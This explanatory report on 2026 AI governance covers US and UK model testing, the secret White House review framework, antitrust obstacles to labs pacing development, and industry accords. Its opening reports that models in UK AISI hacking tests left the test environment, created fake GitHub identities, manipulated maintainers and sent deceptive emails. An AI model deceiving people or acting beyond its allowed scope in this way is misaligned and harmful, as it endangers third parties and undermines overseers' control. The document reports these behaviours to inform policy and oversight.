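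The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, tried to manipulate people who maintain real software, and sent deceptive emails. GitHub confirmed that this broke its terms of service. The researchers still don't fully understand why the models turned from the test environment to real targets.

UK AISI said the actions came from a few connected behaviours, so one bad run could account for many of them. The count of 17 to two therefore doesn't mean that Mythos 5 is more than eight times as dangerous. The testers had also switched off classifiers that ordinary users would have encountered. But the tests showed how the models behaved without that protection, which is useful to a developer that wants to train the behaviour away.

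Testers can easily miss this kind of conduct. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods measured only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. A tester who recorded only whether each hacking task succeeded would have missed the fake identities and the emails.

The tests came too late to affect the first release of Mythos 5, which trusted organisations had been using since June. They also made a government body responsible for the same kind of incident it was trying to prevent. UK AISI is now building stronger network controls and real-time monitoring.

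### CAISI stops publishing

The public knows about those 19 actions because UK AISI disclosed them. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Trump administration officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports while the government carried out the president's new executive order. Congress began asking about the pause in August. CAISI was still not publishing in November, according to an Associated Press story that La Nación ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Outsiders therefore cannot know whether CAISI has seen American models do something similar.

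CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job after four days in April, reportedly because White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of its parent institute is now also CAISI's acting director. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

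Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics of this arrangement fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could raise the centre's profile and bring it more money. Both could happen, since CAISI's warnings would have a better chance of reaching the president, but David Sacks's phone call in May showed that a critic of testing can easily reach him too.

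### The framework of August 2026

The pause in CAISI's reports followed Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June after cancelling an earlier draft in May. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), kept the draft's main design. It directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up the classified hacking test and the voluntary review, with early access for "trusted partners".

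The review lasts up to 30 days instead of 90. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), one other significant change to this part of the order is that the agencies must also consult the commerce secretary. This gives the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department, input on the framework, but the NSA still makes the decision about each model.

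The order directs agencies and places no duty on companies, so a company that declines to take part breaks no rule. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that objects to the NSA's decision can't use the order to challenge it.

A White House official said the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the three companies had not seen the details before the White House briefed companies on Tuesday 4 August. Both reports could be right if the draft changed a lot or if the companies had seen only parts of it.

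The Office of the National Cyber Director hosted that briefing, according to The Information. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those attending, and other reports add Google. Staff attended rather than chief executives. One of Nolan's sources said only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework itself.

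The administration decided not to publish the text. What outsiders know comes mainly from people who described it anonymously to Axios:

- It covers only closed models, whose developers don't let the public download them. A covered model must also have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but neither term is clearly defined.
- It places no restrictions on open models, which anyone can download, once they are out.
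- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.
- Officials from several offices carry out the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The White House announced no agreement, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it is unclear whether anyone signed an agreement.

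Excluding open models also excludes most of the leading Chinese ones. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. Another source said companies take part to stay on good terms with the US government, which China doesn't care about. Some experts warned that lighter treatment of open models could give Chinese developers an advantage. Testers can download a Chinese open model only after its release, when everyone else can too.

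### Attempts to obtain the text

On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework, the names of the participants and the legal authority behind it. It asked them to hurry, partly because Congress might have to decide by 30 September whether to renew legal protections that the government said a related programme needed. The group's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) claims that new frontier models were already going through the secret review. The group sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

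The government soon released 132 pages but blacked out nearly everything of interest. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that two White House technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lawyers expected to agree on a timetable for further releases.

By December there was still no sign that the White House had published the August framework, and it had started newer projects in the meantime. In October the Super Intelligence Force began work on a 120-day timetable and told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The White House's account of a 3 December meeting between officials and developers concerned a different agreement, the accord signed in September. Outsiders can't tell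 whether the August framework is in regular use or has been overtaken.

### The case for secrecy

The best argument for secrecy concerns the tests. If the questions and the passing score were public, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Foreign intelligence services would learn which hacking skills worried the NSA most. Published results could also point attackers to unpatched software that a new model had learned to break.

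Developers may also be more candid in private. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) says that when a company reports a problem, rivals may exploit the information, its reputation may suffer, and it may face lawsuits. The paper adds that a legal duty to disclose test results could discourage some companies from testing thoroughly. A company that expected its worst results to be made public might send CAISI a model with the safeguards left on.

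Trade secrets need protection too. An unreleased model can be worth a great deal to a competitor, and using reviewers from several offices increases the number of people who could leak information. The executive order therefore requires confidentiality and protection for intellectual property.

These are good reasons to hide test questions, results and technical details, but not the rules, such as how long a review lasts, who conducts it and how officials choose trusted partners. The order classifies the hacking test but not the framework. The White House official who defended the decision said only that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" documents to everyone, which doesn't explain why they should be kept private.

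CAISI's May announcement showed that a government can describe the terms of testing without exposing a model's weaknesses. UK AISI went further and published embarrassing results about two named models. It is unknown whether this has made developers less forthcoming with the UK government.

### The case against it, and the replies

Outsiders can't check a review whose terms they don't know. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stronger AI rules, wrote: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, warned that the secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". An official could go easy on a politically friendly company, and its competitors might never find out.

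People who disagree about regulation share this objection. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that the public would not learn the criteria, the companies involved or the partners. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another think tank that favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the testing openly and has co-sponsored a bill for that purpose. Even OpenAI's Chris Lehane had hoped for a national framework with "defined criteria" and "timelines", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026).

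The administration's defenders can reply that Congress could examine the framework in private, as it does intelligence programmes. Such scrutiny would be a real check, but Congress was already struggling to find out why CAISI had stopped publishing.

Smaller developers have a different complaint. A company that was not briefed may have to decide whether to volunteer for a review without knowing what it involves. Makers of open models aren't sure whether they could submit one, and some fear that customers will prefer closed models with the government's apparent approval. Most small companies have no model powerful enough to need a review, so they avoid a delay of up to 30 days. But a company that is catching up needs to know when the rules will start to apply to it. Publishing the framework would only partly help, because the threshold for coverage would still be classified.

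Early access is valuable too, because a software company or bank that becomes a trusted partner can repair its systems before its competitors do. Developers at the August meeting could also ask what officials wanted. The government has to start with some companies, and those with the strongest models are the obvious choice, but it could publish its criteria for choosing partners without revealing any flaw in their systems.

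Allied governments are also uninformed. When Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) appeared, it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. Ministers who had lost access to Anthropic's models in June therefore still didn't know how to keep access to the next one.

Secrecy may also make it harder for developers to slow down together. In the assurance game, a company will wait only if it is confident enough that its rivals will wait too. If nobody announces who has submitted a model, a company that accepts a 30-day review can't be sure that its competitors have done the same. Even a public list of participants would help, without revealing anything about how the models work.

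### Which recipient gets what

Kolt and colleagues propose sending different kinds of information to different recipients, while most participants in this dispute treat information as either public or secret. Three of the ten worked on the paper while employed at Google DeepMind, so the proposal partly reflects what a developer might accept.

| Information | Examples | Government | Other participating developers | Independent experts |
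|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training methods and data, computing power, upcoming training runs | Yes | No | No |
| Risks and harms | Safety test results, incidents and near misses, signs of dangerous abilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, security standards, failures of internal procedures | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A developer receives information only if it contributes some. This gives companies a reason to join and stops others from benefiting without taking any risk. Reports to competitors and experts could leave out the company's name, which the government would normally see, although readers might guess it from the details. A developer could also limit what it tells different parts of the government, for example by sending evidence of a biological danger only to the agencies that deal with such dangers.

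Companies could pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith. If reporting became compulsory, the law could protect companies from liability for what they disclosed and punish false reports.

The categories overlap. A new alignment technique may make a model both safer and more useful, so it could belong in the first row or the third. The second row is riskier for a capability race. If the other participants hear that one company's model can now find and exploit software flaws unaided, they learn how advanced that company is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that knowledge makes close rivals cut their precautions, though Emery-Xu and colleagues expect the opposite in most races.

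Kolt and colleagues also want government recipients to be secure, technically competent, able to act and independent. CAISI has the technical experience, but its budget, lack of legal powers and new reporting line to the White House weaken its ability to act and its independence.

### Early warnings by zone

Under the August framework, developers are asked for models that are almost finished. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, argue that governments should receive information much earlier. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They start from a red line, a level of risk that nobody should accept without adequate safeguards, and identify the lesser abilities that a model would probably acquire before reaching it. They then sort these *precursory capabilities* into zones by how close each is to the line.

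Suppose the red line were a model that could disable a power grid without human help. The ability to find known flaws in industrial software might fall in a zone far from that line, and the ability to plan a long intrusion without supervision might fall in a closer one. A developer would report each ability as soon as it found it in its own tests, even if release was months away. Bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI would receive the reports, protect them more strictly the closer the zone was to the red line, and classify them if necessary. These bodies would also share the reports with counterpart institutes that could keep them equally secure.

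In 2024 the rules were much looser. Pistillo and Stix examined the main voluntary commitments that developers had made to governments and found none that required them to share information about dangerous capabilities before release. Sometimes even the public report came late, as when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its safety report 86 days later.

The scheme would give officials time to prepare, but a company that tests less would have less to report, which is also a weakness of deadlines for incident reports. Developers and governments would also have to agree on the zones, and a model might cross the red line in a way nobody had foreseen. Classified exchanges usually take place between allies, so the scheme would do little to reassure Beijing.

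### Models that stay inside the company

The research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. Nolan calls internal use a blind spot in many earlier proposals for governing AI, and most of the testing described here also leaves it out.

CAISI knows about some unreleased models because it has tested them. But its agreements are voluntary, and nothing published shows that developers must tell it about every model their staff use. The August framework would not cover the months of internal use before a model is nearly ready. Nolan thinks the framework's limits on employees' access may apply to the developer's own staff, which would interrupt internal use for up to 30 days, but the leaked wording could equally refer to government reviewers.

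President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on training runs above a certain size, along with the results of safety tests, whether or not they planned a release. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Anthropic promised in its safety policy, as Pistillo and Stix described it in 2024, to notify the US government when a model needed stronger protection than the company's usual standard. In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, the AI Act's threshold for high-impact capabilities. Pistillo and Stix thought it was still unclear how much of the required information developers had to submit before release.

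California's SB 53 deals with internal use most directly. Companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets out in writing. They are confidential, and only staff who need the information may see them.

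The law therefore gives one government information about internal models, but the company carries out the assessment and writes the summary. The state emergency agency that receives the summary doesn't test the model, and the law doesn't require it to pass the summary to CAISI. If OpenAI assessed the risks of its research prototype before the attack on Hugging Face, the public has no right to see what it told the state.

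## The laboratories' call for a slower pace and the White House accord

The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, though bitter rivals, were quietly lobbying officials together while the August testing framework was being written. They wanted government reviews to cover competitors with weaker models, such as Meta and SpaceXAI (also called xAI), and they warned officials about Chinese open models. Some of those competitors wanted officials to concentrate on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were the most capable and so potentially the most dangerous.

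Both positions suited the companies that held them, because a review that delayed only the leaders would help everyone else catch up, and one that covered everyone would protect the lead. Asking the government to review a rival's models is also very different from offering to slow one's own development.

By the end of November, the heads of both companies had publicly asked for slower development, and each company had paused some of its work. The companies had not announced an agreement on how slowly to go, and American competition law makes such an agreement legally risky.

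### The employees' letter

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they included Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. The statement's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing frontier development. Their main worry was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

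The letter did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of slowing later, with a third party to support it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that the signatories acknowledged that competition kept any laboratory from slowing alone.

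That Wednesday, Sam Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI had helped shape the letter. He also said he had talked with White House officials about "the need to pace it as the models get more capable". Axios' *AI's manifesto war* adds that he wanted the government, not any one company, to hold the tools and make the decisions.

But Altman mostly used those meetings to preview the abilities of Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model family, which was still unreleased. Officials therefore heard both that AI development might soon need to slow down and that an American company was about to pull further ahead. They could have taken the second message as a reason to ignore the first. Altman's account establishes that he raised the idea of slowing down, but not that anyone in the White House agreed.

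### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the letter by asking for slower progress now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, which had alarmed him. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers.

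He thought the pause some people demanded in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. Today's models do show them, and he believed an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

His plan had three steps, which he said companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

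1. Each frontier developer gives *embedded evaluators* from an outside organisation, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

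Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators are meant to make a developer's promise to slow down believable. An outside tester who receives a finished model can't tell whether its developer skipped a check during training or started the next training run early, but an evaluator on site might find out.

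Rivals replied within hours. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and said OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. He wrote that it had been "a primary topic of discussions" inside the company for weeks, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

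Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman's promise on evaluators was specific enough for outsiders to check later. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk soon qualified his support, saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

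Musk's version would leave the race running inside the laboratories, whereas Amodei wanted to slow the improvement itself.

President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". This was a serious problem for the second step, because Amodei had acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

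Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to start training a new model in March. Each can decide on its own to wait until June without breaking competition law, but if their chief executives agree to wait, they may have committed a crime, even if both want to prevent a disaster.

The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement need not be written down. If two executives discussed a delay by phone and both companies then delayed, a court could treat the call as evidence that they had agreed. The Justice Department can prosecute serious violations as felonies, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

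The law firm Holland & Knight says an agreement to slow AI development could count as an *output restriction*, in which competitors limit the quantity, quality or pace of what they produce. Customers would get a better model later than they would under competition. The same reasoning could apply to several limits Amodei suggested, including caps on computing power and on the use of AI to improve AI.

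A court would then choose between two tests. Under the *per se* test, it condemns certain agreements, including bare promises among competitors to produce less, without examining their effects. Under the *rule of reason*, which applies when a restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, it weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight think hardly any safety argument would save a pacing agreement from the *per se* test. They expect a court to look more favorably on companies that fund safety research together while each sets its own timetable.

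Safety may not be a sufficient defence under the rule of reason either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make buildings shoddy and dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the argument assumed that competition itself was unreasonable. A laboratory that says competition makes AI unsafe is making much the same argument.

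Common standards are probably easier to defend than a common date. Under a standard, any company could move ahead once its model passed a test, whereas an agreed date would hold back even a company whose model was ready. Hassabis had proposed a standards body on 14 July, funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government. But if a group of leading companies set a test that only they could afford to pass, their rivals would have good grounds to sue.

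### What the research law covers

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress first passed in 1984 under a shorter name, encourages competitors to do research together. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement can also limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages.

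OpenAI and Anthropic could probably use the Act for a joint laboratory that looked for ways to detect deception in models. It would not help them much with a promise to postpone their next models. The Act's definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, unless the restriction is reasonably needed to protect confidential information. A pacing agreement consists of such restrictions. Holland & Knight therefore describes the protection as only partial.

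### What government involvement changes

Informal approval from the White House would not make an agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials knew about their scheme and approved of it. The Supreme Court said that officials may have "winked at" the scheme, but this gave the companies no immunity because they had not used the formal process Congress had set out for obtaining it. If an official had privately told Altman in July to go ahead and coordinate with Anthropic, that would have given OpenAI little protection.

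In a 1961 case about railway companies, the Supreme Court held that competitors may lobby together for a law even if it would hurt their rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore lawfully ask for a rule that slowed them both, along with Meta. They risked prosecution only if they agreed between themselves to slow down.

A law requiring every developer to wait would remove most of the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with competitors. Congress could also exempt certain safety agreements. Amodei mentioned "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions" in a footnote to his September essay.

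Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might help. It already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies when conditions threaten national defence, and it gives participants a legal defence against antitrust claims. The government used it to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Government lawyers would find it harder to argue that national defence required slower AI development, and the president, who would have to approve the agreement, had just refused to slow down.

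The antitrust agencies can reassure companies in narrower cases. A company can ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, which says whether the department currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement. A favourable letter would lower the risk of prosecution but would not stop customers or state governments from suing. In December 2024 the department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, removing one source of advice on the legal limits.

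### What the Frontier Model Forum can share

Competing AI developers can still warn one another about danger through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI.

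Cybersecurity offers the closest legal precedent. In a 2014 joint statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to break antitrust law. Such exchanges are usually technical, unlike sharing prices or business plans. By the same logic, a Forum member should be able to tell the others how a new jailbreak works, but telling them when it will start its next training run would carry a much greater antitrust risk.

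Information about capabilities falls between the two, because a warning about what a new model can do also reveals how advanced its developer is. The 2014 statement did not address such information. The Forum can therefore help its members respond to a common danger, but the information they would need to coordinate a slowdown, such as training dates and computing budgets, is the hardest for them to exchange lawfully.

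### The accord of 29 September

Just over two weeks after Amodei's first essay, AI executives had lunch with Trump at the White House. House Speaker Mike Johnson and cabinet members were there, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that day: Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

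The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company promised four "layers of controls and audits":

- controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release, and that keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that someone fixes any problems;
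- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal and external reviewers.

The companies also agreed to meet to develop standards and best practices. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law as the technology changes.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. The accord creates no legal penalty for a company that ignores it.

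The accord's outside auditor may also do much less than an embedded evaluator. Under the accord, a company could hire an auditor to visit twice a year and confirm that its alarms worked. At OpenAI in June, an alarm worked during a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised against stopping the test. An embedded evaluator would have been more likely to notice that advice. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text specifies no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could both pass an audit after very different examinations.

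Amodei later wrote that the accord had advocated steps similar to the evaluators he wanted. That is fair with regard to outside scrutiny, and the promise to prevent unintended hacking was a direct response to the summer's intrusions. Zuckerberg called it a "significant positive step" that every major American laboratory had committed to controls and audits. But when the companies met officials on 3 December, more than two months after signing, they were still promising to hire outside auditors.

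These accounts of the lunch list the guests and the terms, but do not say whether Amodei or Brockman asked for a slower pace and was turned down, or never asked. The companies could use the regular meetings to work on common safety tests. However, Trump's signature does not exempt them from antitrust law, and discussing training schedules at the same meetings would again raise concerns under the Sherman Act.

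### The essays of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) moved from coordination to legislation, asking Congress for a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would carry out mandatory tests. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the government could also block the training or release of a model that reached a certain capability level without matching improvements in safety.

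Under the speed limit, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait, which Amodei compared to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

To illustrate the brake, suppose today's best model needs eight months to build a successor, and each successor works twice as fast as the one before. New models would arrive after eight, 12, 14 and 15 months. If work on the next model stopped for three months after each arrival, the fourth model would come in month 24 instead, and the gap between models could never fall below three months. In reality, developers would keep working with their older models during the wait. The fourth model would then arrive in month 19 in this example, so the rule would slow the acceleration without preventing it. People would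 still get three months to study each model before it helped design another.

Hours later Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people's abilities grew. Developers would also have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing.

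OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten every time, its perplexity is 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5, so a lower number is better. OpenAI promised to publish its own figures over time, even though competitors could learn from them.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes some weaknesses of this measure. Pachocki admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI also calculates its figures on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Amodei nevertheless welcomed the idea as a step towards a common measure.

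| | White House accord | Amodei's proposed law | OpenAI's proposed standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on pace | None | A 60- to 90-day wait, and capability thresholds | Capability thresholds |
| Who sets the limit | – | Congress and government agencies | Developers together, with no specific role for government |
| Who checks | Company staff, an outside auditor and a board committee | Agencies or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Not stated |
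| If a company breaks the rule | No legal penalty | The government could block a model | Not stated |

OpenAI's approach looks easier to start because companies could begin without Congress. But it raises the antitrust problem, since competitors who agree on a maximum capability are agreeing on the quality of what they sell. Amodei's proposed law would mostly avoid that problem, though Congress would have to pass it. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that large Democratic gains in the midterm elections and growing public concern had made safety legislation more likely.

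### What the companies actually delayed

Anthropic postponed *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also held back general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It adopted a shorter version of the proposed wait, under which a new model that advances the frontier may not help for 14 days with research on future models, except safety work.

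OpenAI had already paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, a step it said came "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman complained that they kept making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, Anthropic gave up half of it. The delay is a smaller share of the American lead over China, which he put at no more than six to 12 months in most cases.

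Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The company alone decides when its security is good enough. Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus of 26 October that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. The post accepts that the delay was real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

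Embedded evaluators could answer part of this objection. Anthropic says that some have begun work. With employee-like access, they could confirm when a training run began, if their terms let them publish it. Earlier in the autumn, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely with the help of AI. Outsiders could not have learned this from a press release, but the finding might also persuade a rival to hurry.

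The developers kept releasing models throughout this period. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although Hassabis had supported pacing and Pichai had signed the accord. A defender can fairly reply that the developers had already trained these models, and that Amodei asked for slower improvement, not a halt to releases. Still, each release helps to pay for the next training run and gives competitors a new target.

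The financial cost to Anthropic is hard to see. Its shares rose almost 16% on the day of the second essay. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Still, the rise makes it harder to argue that a pause of this length hurts a company's share price.

### The charge of regulatory capture

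*Regulatory capture* happens when companies bend the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, repeated the accusation after the November essay. He argued that regulating laboratories with large legal teams would let them write the rules and shut everyone else out. He also complained that Amodei wanted to give officials a kill switch without saying who would control the officials.

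Anthropic's position in the race makes the suspicion reasonable. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September that the company was winning and preparing to sell shares while it advised everyone to slow down. The leading company benefits if a slowdown keeps competitors in their current order. Through their joint lobbying in July, OpenAI and Anthropic also tried to extend government reviews to their competitors.

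The details of the proposals fit the accusation less well. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, whose heaviest duties fall on the largest developers. The proposed wait would most hurt a company whose new models are very good at building their successors, as Anthropic's are. A company that was behind could use those 60 to 90 days to catch up. Mandatory tests are a greater worry for small companies, because a test costs about the same for every company and a start-up that reached the threshold would have less money to pay for it.

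Antitrust law also makes the lobbying look less sinister. Companies that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown would have to ask the government to impose one, so both sincere and self-interested companies would lobby Washington for regulation. The content of the rules they propose is better evidence of their motives than the lobbying itself. Officials should be more suspicious of a rule that exempts the companies that proposed it, or of a test that only those companies know how to pass.

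Other critics think the companies are asking for too little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's plan to stay ahead so that rivals will copy its safety practices, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's idea of the top woefully inadequate and notes that, by Amodei's account, a company can still set an example from second place.

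### Open models

Huang and Zuckerberg think powerful AI is more dangerous if a few companies and governments control it than if it spreads widely. On 24 July Huang argued that open models give more tools to American developers and to people defending against hackers, and he persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter in support. Four days later Zuckerberg described widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a handful of organisations controlling the future.

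On this view, pacing could do harm even if it worked. If the strongest models stayed inside three or four companies for longer, those companies would have abilities that nobody else could examine or match. A hospital that wanted to test its defences would have to wait for one of them to grant access.

The usual reply is that a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Congress could make Anthropic wait 90 days before using a new model for research, but would struggle to enforce the same wait on thousands of people with their own copies. OpenAI tried to support both sides. It signed Huang's letter and, according to The Information, warned officials about Chinese open models the same summer.

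Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests, and tighter controls on the chips and distillation that help Chinese developers build open models. He did not ask for a blanket ban on such models. In his second essay he also supported three bills that lawmakers were trying to attach to a defence bill. The three bills would require closer tracking of Nvidia's chips abroad, restrict the chipmaking equipment that China can buy and ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. OpenAI backed them too. If Congress passed these bills but not the speed limit, it would slow Chinese developers without limiting American ones.

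## The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The third step in Amodei's September plan was for democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Eight days after he published it, American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in more than two years. They discussed how to warn each other about accidents, and neither government offered to slow down.
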